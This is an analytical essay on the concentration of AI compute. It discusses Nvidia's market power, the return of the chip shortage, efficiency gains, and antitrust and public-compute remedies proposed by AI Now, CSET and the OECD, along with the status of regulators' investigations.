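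Anthropic still needs an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 30 percent of peak speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three days. Anthropic uses them the rest of the year to serve customers and to run the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The first step of the argument therefore still holds if it is amended to apply to chips rather than model size, since a leading developer needs many more chips even though it may not need a much bigger model.

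Better algorithms also help those with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $256 million to train today would cost about $43 million next year and $7 million the year after.

Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why efficiency gains don't remove the leaders' advantage. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but it also gives every developer more performance for the same budget (the performance effect). If one company spends $1 billion and another $10 million, a sixfold improvement lets them build what would previously have cost $6 billion and $60 million, so the ratio between them is still 100 to 1.

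There is a limit to how far the smaller company can fall behind. With a hundredth of the leader's budget, it matches the leader's present model after log 100 ÷ log 6, or about 2.6 years. With a tenth, it needs about 1.3 years. These estimates assume that new methods spread freely and work equally well at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, which concerns a different debate, that many methods don't work equally well at every scale. Some save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so the smaller company would probably take longer to catch up. A customer that wants routine emails summarised can tolerate a delay of two or three years, but one that wants the best available AI programmer may not.

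Chinese developers are the best test of how much a chip shortage holds back a competitor. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. Yet Akimitsu reports that their open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price, so the figure exaggerates the Chinese share of the world market. Still, it shows that developers with few chips can make models that many people choose to use. Some of these users are start-ups that never have to train a large model themselves, although Meyers and Bourreau warn that such start-ups would be vulnerable if developers stopped releasing open models.

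### The return of the shortage

The shortage that eased in 2024 is back. In October 2026 the H100, which went on sale in 2022, was renting for more than the sub-$2 price that Copenhagen Economics had reported for 2024, although a chip of that age should be losing value. On a call with investors in November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a more recent chip, had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026), an account of the call, also reports her saying that the price of model output had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, while weekly use on OpenRouter had grown 35-fold in a year. Kress has an interest in describing demand as strong, but the October transactions also suggest that it is.

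Customers of AI models are therefore getting lower prices while developers pay more for chips. Competition seems to be making developers pass efficiency gains on to users, but it does not lower the developers' own costs.

When the shortage returned, rents rose even though many firms were competing to supply chips. The H100 prices advertised in October came from 34 separate providers, which suggests that a lack of capacity drove rents up rather than collusion or a dominant provider. Capacity depends on electricity as well as chips, and Akimitsu notes that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

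Nvidia considers a customer's finances when it decides who gets chips. Kress said that all customers pay the same price, and that Nvidia checks whether a customer's site and funding are ready before it ships. It also asks some customers without an investment-grade credit rating whether anyone has already committed to buying the computing power. These precautions are sensible for a supplier that can't meet every order, but they favour companies with wealthy parent companies or large contracts. A small cloud firm can therefore lose its place in the queue even if Nvidia doesn't intend to exclude it.

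### Nvidia's market power

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so it charged about four times what its products cost to make. Research and other operating expenses were another 8 percent of revenue, which left about two-thirds as operating profit.

Market power is the more likely explanation for much of Nvidia's profit, although a shortage can produce high margins even in a competitive market, because buyers bid against one another. Several hyperscalers design their own chips, yet hyperscalers as a group still bought $60.1 billion worth of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. They would have little reason to pay four times the cost of production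 if they had a full substitute.

The use of chips that compete with Nvidia's has grown. At the end of 2025, Google's TPUs had almost as much computing power as 4 million H100s, and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. But Google was already one of the largest cloud companies, and Huawei benefited from American export controls that kept Nvidia's better chips out. Neither is much like the independent chip designer that AI Now hoped to see. If TPUs replace more of Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia will have less power, but Google will occupy more stages of the supply chain.

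The growth of smaller clouds is better evidence that new firms are entering the market. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses outside the hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, and rose from roughly 31 to 44 percent of its data-centre revenue. This growth could slow or reverse the rise in the hyperscalers' share of all AI chips, but Epoch AI's figures for that share stop at the end of 2025. Some of the new capacity will reach the hyperscalers anyway, since Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and leases them to its own customers.

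Nvidia is tying itself more closely to its customers and suppliers. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, which Meyers and Bourreau had listed among the independent AI firms. It will also guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with OpenAI's 20-year leases on a data-centre site in Ohio. In one quarter, it raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, mostly through multi-year orders for memory. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 75 percent in the year to January 2028, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, so it has good reason to secure its supplies. But only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia's competitors have to buy from them too.

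## Which remedies could work, and what has been tried

Vipra and Myers West proposed seven antitrust measures in 2023. Three would split companies that operate at several stages of the supply chain, by separating cloud services from chip design, chips from the software that runs on them, and AI models from cloud services. Another would require compute providers to treat their customers equally. Under the remaining three, competition authorities would stop harmful mergers early, act against abuses such as forced bundling, and apply the rules for online marketplaces to services like Amazon's Bedrock. The report gives most of the measures a paragraph each and doesn't rank them, although the order of priority matters.

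Vipra and Myers West also propose banning noncompete clauses, which would let engineers who know how to get the most out of scarce chips move to smaller firms. The FTC adopted such a ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Vipra and Myers West would also limit the collection of personal data and its reuse to train models. This would stop cloud companies from adding data from services such as Gmail to their advantage in chips.

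### Separating cloud services from chip design

A developer that tunes its code to Google's TPUs rents them mostly from Google, so changing cloud provider means changing chips too. If cloud companies did not design chips, they would all buy from outside designers, and developers could move their code between clouds more easily.

A flat ban would remove the strongest competition to Nvidia, the main outside chip designer. That competition comes from the cloud companies' own chips, above all Google's. Vipra and Myers West cite chip designers' fears that cloud companies will start designing chips or become strong enough to dictate chip prices, but either development would benefit Nvidia's customers.

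Cloud companies are also better placed than most start-ups to challenge Nvidia. According to Vipra and Myers West, the cost of designing chips was growing by 24 percent a year and the cost of fabricating them by 11 percent, while the semiconductor market grew by only 7 percent. A designer has to sell a great many chips to recover these costs. Google has guaranteed demand because it uses so many chips itself, and its own engineers can write the software they need without first persuading outside programmers to leave CUDA.

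A cloud company that designs its own accelerators avoids paying Nvidia's margin. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make. Nvidia would sell it for about $40,000 at its present gross margin, whereas a cloud company with an equally good design would pay $10,000 plus a share of the design costs. If a separation order turned the cloud company's design team into an independent company charging $25,000, the former parent would pay up to $15,000 more per chip. Other cloud companies would save $15,000 on each Nvidia chip they replaced. Whether the separation lowered costs overall would depend on how many of them the new company won as customers.

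AI Now's best reply is that the chip business could continue after separation. Vipra and Myers West do not say it has to close. An authority could order Google to spin off its TPU team, with a contract to keep supplying Google for several years. Microsoft and Oracle might buy from the new company even if they would not want to depend on Google. The rule could also apply to Nvidia, which would have to give up DGX Cloud and perhaps its stakes in smaller cloud firms.

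The argument for spinning off Google's TPU business is good in principle, but doing so now would be risky. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, and a separate company could lose much of that knowledge. It would also have to compete with Nvidia for memory and TSMC's manufacturing capacity without Google's money. If it failed, Nvidia would be stronger and nobody could easily rebuild the TPU business. A spin-off would be safer once developers could easily leave CUDA. Until then, an authority could get part of the benefit by requiring cloud companies to offer their chips to outside buyers.

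### Opening Nvidia's software

Vipra and Myers West suggest two ways to reduce the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia. Nvidia could lose control of the software, or it could keep CUDA but be required to make it work with other companies' chips.

An independent owner of CUDA would have reason to support AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. But Nvidia gives CUDA away because it makes its money on hardware. A separate company would need another source of income, and it would need to see each chip designer's plans early enough to tune the software before a new chip went on sale.

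Compulsory interoperability is less drastic. Nvidia would have to publish the technical details that other firms need to run CUDA programs, and could not use its licences to stop them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* that setting standards this early may entrench the dominant supplier's system. If everyone standardised on CUDA, Nvidia's competitors would always be catching up with its latest version. The OECD suggests that governments could support open-source alternatives instead. Inference may be the best place to start, since Japan's competition authority sees more room for competition there than in training.

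A 1956 antitrust settlement is an encouraging precedent for opening up a dominant firm's technology. It required AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, to license more than 7,800 patents without charge and stay out of other industries. CSET cites economists who found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent, with small and medium-sized companies responsible for much of the increase. The comparison with CUDA is limited because those gains came in industries that AT&T could not enter, while opening CUDA would be meant to create competition in Nvidia's own market. CUDA also needs constant updating, unlike the finished invention described in a patent.

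### Separating AI models from cloud services

Vipra and Myers West argue that splitting off the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon would remove the companies' incentive to favour their own models over those of their cloud customers. CSET also recommends using antitrust law to split them off. It points out that the three companies get computing power at cost while other developers pay a markup, and that they can use cloud profits to subsidise their own models.

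Customers may benefit from that subsidy while it lasts. After a separation, Google DeepMind would have to rent chips during a shortage and might well raise its prices. It is also unclear who would keep the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about a third of Google's computing power at the end of 2025, and Google needs much of the rest for search, advertising and YouTube.

A larger gap is that a ban on owning both a cloud and a model developer might not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, because the dependence that AI Now described came mostly from minority investments and long supply contracts. In a January 2025 study of these partnerships, the FTC's staff identified three possible harms: the deals could affect other firms' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for developers to switch clouds, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.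 The staff called these areas to watch and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

If the rule also banned cloud companies' investments, new developers would lose an important source of money for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably cope better than in 2023, because each now buys from several suppliers, but a start-up in their 2023 position might never get started. A narrower rule against exclusive contracts would preserve the investment and reduce developers' dependence on cloud companies.

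### Equal treatment for customers

Governments have long required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on equal terms. Vipra and Myers West would apply a similar duty to companies that control key stages of the compute supply chain, whether or not those companies also had to separate their businesses.

Equal terms are hard to define for AI chips. A customer that commits to 100,000 chips for five years costs less to serve, per chip, than one that rents eight for an afternoon, so some price differences are fair. The OECD adds that a "reasonable" price is difficult to determine when suppliers spend so much on research. In a shortage, the regulator would also have to decide which customers get chips.

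China has tried a version of this remedy on Nvidia. In 2020 its market regulator approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centres, with conditions. For six years Nvidia had to supply its GPUs and Mellanox's products to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It also had to keep them compatible with other companies' equipment. The European Commission had cleared the same deal unconditionally.

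The Chinese regulator later accused Nvidia of breaking these commitments and announced a preliminary finding against it in September 2025. By then, US export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that some observers saw the case as retaliation, and that China dropped it after trade agreements with the United States. The case therefore gives little evidence on whether equal-treatment rules improve competition, but it does show that a supplier can keep such a promise only if its own government allows the sales.

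Rules on switching are simpler to enforce. CSET recommends banning the fees that cloud companies charge customers for taking their data elsewhere. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will prohibit charges for switching providers. The ban should help businesses that store a lot of data, but it will do little for a developer that can't find enough chips at any other provider.

### Nvidia, Arm and the limits of merger control

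The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, and Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned the $40 billion deal two months later. Vipra and Myers West write that the FTC intervened "by blocking" the purchase. The lawsuit probably had much the same effect as a ban, and it supports AI Now's advice to intervene early. But no court ruled on the FTC's claim that Nvidia would have used Arm to harm its competitors, so the case is a weaker legal precedent than "blocking" implies.

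Companies can also get much of what an acquisition would give them by hiring a competitor's key staff and licensing its technology. Microsoft did this with the AI developer Inflection. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the deal was a merger but was unlikely to reduce competition substantially, while the German authority found that it fell outside its thresholds for review. Nvidia spent more than $900 million on a similar arrangement with Enfabrica, a chip start-up. Several countries have responded by giving their authorities powers to examine deals below the usual thresholds.

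Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face is a conventional acquisition, so it should be easier to review. Vipra and Myers West specifically asked authorities to look closely when Nvidia or a large technology company buys an AI firm.

### Where the investigations stand

Most official action since 2023 has been studies and investigations. The table lists the furthest step each authority is known to have taken.

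| Authority | Subject | Furthest step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC | Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers | Staff study, January 2025 | Possible harms |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia | Reported inquiry, 2024 | None published by December 2025 |
| Chinese market regulator | Nvidia's promises on Mellanox | Preliminary finding, September 2025; reportedly dropped | Breach, provisionally |
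| French competition authority | Generative AI | Opinion, June 2024 | Possible harms |
| French competition authority | Nvidia | Raid in September 2023, then a confirmed investigation | None published by December 2025 |
| UK CMA | Cloud services | Final decision, July 2025 | Competition not working well |
| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Preliminary findings, June 2026 | Both should be "gatekeepers", provisionally |

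Sources disagree about some of these. Kirkwood writes that the French study found Nvidia was probably abusing its dominance through price fixing, restricted production and unfair contracts, but the OECD describes the same study as raising potential concerns about suppliers in dominant positions. A separate French investigation concerns Nvidia's actual conduct. In the United States, officials reportedly wanted to know whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from competitors. Kirkwood says the Justice Department sent a subpoena in September 2024, but Nvidia said at the time that it had checked with the department and had not received one.

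The British decision is the firmest conclusion in the table. The CMA found that fees and technical barriers discouraged customers from switching clouds, and that Microsoft's software licences put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. It did not order a remedy, but its inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider using newer powers that let it set rules for individual companies with "strategic market status". The investigation covered cloud services in general, so it provides little evidence about the supply of AI chips.

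The EU is using the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. Neither Amazon Web Services nor Microsoft Azure meets the law's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services…* (2026) gives three reasons for designating them anyway: they are the two largest clouds in the EU, switching away from them is expensive, and their AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud. The third reason is close to AI Now's argument.

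Designation as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would give Amazon and Microsoft six months to comply. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft, but no decision came in November. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designation was coming, but that the European Commission had not confirmed it. The Commission is also investigating whether the law's existing duties suit cloud services. Like similar laws elsewhere, the DMA was designed for digital platforms and mostly does not cover hardware, so Nvidia's chip business would be unaffected.

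None of these steps splits up a company. As of 2025, the OECD had found no completed enforcement action directly concerning the supply of AI infrastructure.

Ordinary antitrust cases can be slow. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for offering computer makers rebates that shut out AMD, and the EU's highest court finally sided with Intel on the rebates in 2024. A case about how Nvidia sold the H100 could easily outlast several generations of chips. CSET therefore favours rules that apply in advance. There is also a reasonable argument for waiting. The OECD cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that each large company wants to make the stages it doesn't dominate cheap and competitive, and think that at least seven major companies may end up operating across the supply chain. Google's challenge to Nvidia fits that prediction. The argument is less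 helpful for stages where a single supplier has no serious competitor, such as ASML in lithography machines.

### Subsidies and public compute

Governments can also spend money on compute. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors and a 25 percent tax credit for manufacturing them. Vipra and Myers West feared that companies already dominant in chipmaking would capture the subsidies. Their example was TSMC's planned $40 billion investment in Arizona, which would spread production geographically but leave it with the same company. Chips made there would still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

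The outcome was mixed. In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, a dominant firm, and up to $7.9 billion to Intel, a struggling American competitor trying to catch up. The CHIPS Act's main purpose was to bring factories to the United States, and a government with that aim would naturally subsidize the company that builds the best ones.

Vipra and Myers West had a similar worry about the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers shared computing power and data. Its task force wanted at least 18 providers, but the two argued that in a shortage the programme would probably still have to rent from one of the large clouds. They added that the bill to establish it did not require the system to work across several clouds. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with publicly funded supercomputers and corporate donations,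 including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The foundation runs the pilot, so CSET overstates the role of private cloud providers when it describes them as administering the resource. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a permanent operations centre.

These sums can support a lot of university research, but they are too small to put much pressure on Amazon's prices. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, $20 million pays for 7.3 million hours of H100 time, about 8 percent of what a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs. The £100 million that the UK planned in 2023 to spend on chips would have bought roughly 3,000 H100s at that year's server prices.

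A government-run cloud open to commercial developers might work, because developers could switch to it if private clouds charged too much or imposed harsh terms. CSET compares the idea to the US Postal Service, which competes with FedEx and UPS. The proposal is most attractive if cloud computing is a natural monopoly, because new private competitors would then tend to disappear. CSET doubts that the market is so closed, given the success of CoreWeave and Oracle. A public cloud that bought its chips from Nvidia during a shortage would weaken the cloud companies' position but add to Nvidia's sales.

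The EU's plans are much larger. Its EuroHPC programme already provides publicly funded supercomputers, and in November 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion. The Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each. If those were as fast as Nvidia's B200, seven sites would have the power of about 1.6 million H100s, close to what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the sites would be partnerships with private investors, so only partly public. Kirkwood also points out that American companies, including Nvidia, are selling Europe much of its "sovereign" AI infrastructure.

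Public computing programmes can support models that others can use. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a large language model, on France's public Jean Zay supercomputer and then released it. Whether such programmes reduce concentration depends on the conditions attached to them. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats these machines as shared resources and applies principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems. For example, there should be clear rules about who may use the resource and what they owe in return, and users should have a say in changing those rules. AI Now's concerns suggest further conditions, such as buying chips from more than one designer and choosing software that runs on all of them.

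By 2025 AI Now had become more sceptical of public spending on AI. In *Artificial Power*, it argued that companies were using talk of "public-interest AI" to obtain taxpayers' money with no clear benefit to anyone else, and it rejected the pursuit of ever larger models. On that view, a public data centre that trains the same kind of model as OpenAI mainly gives Nvidia another customer. AI Now's position fits better with CSET's proposal to fund research on models that need less computing power and to require that the results be made public. The largest developers would use those results too, but small companies would need to rent fewer chips from them or their partners.
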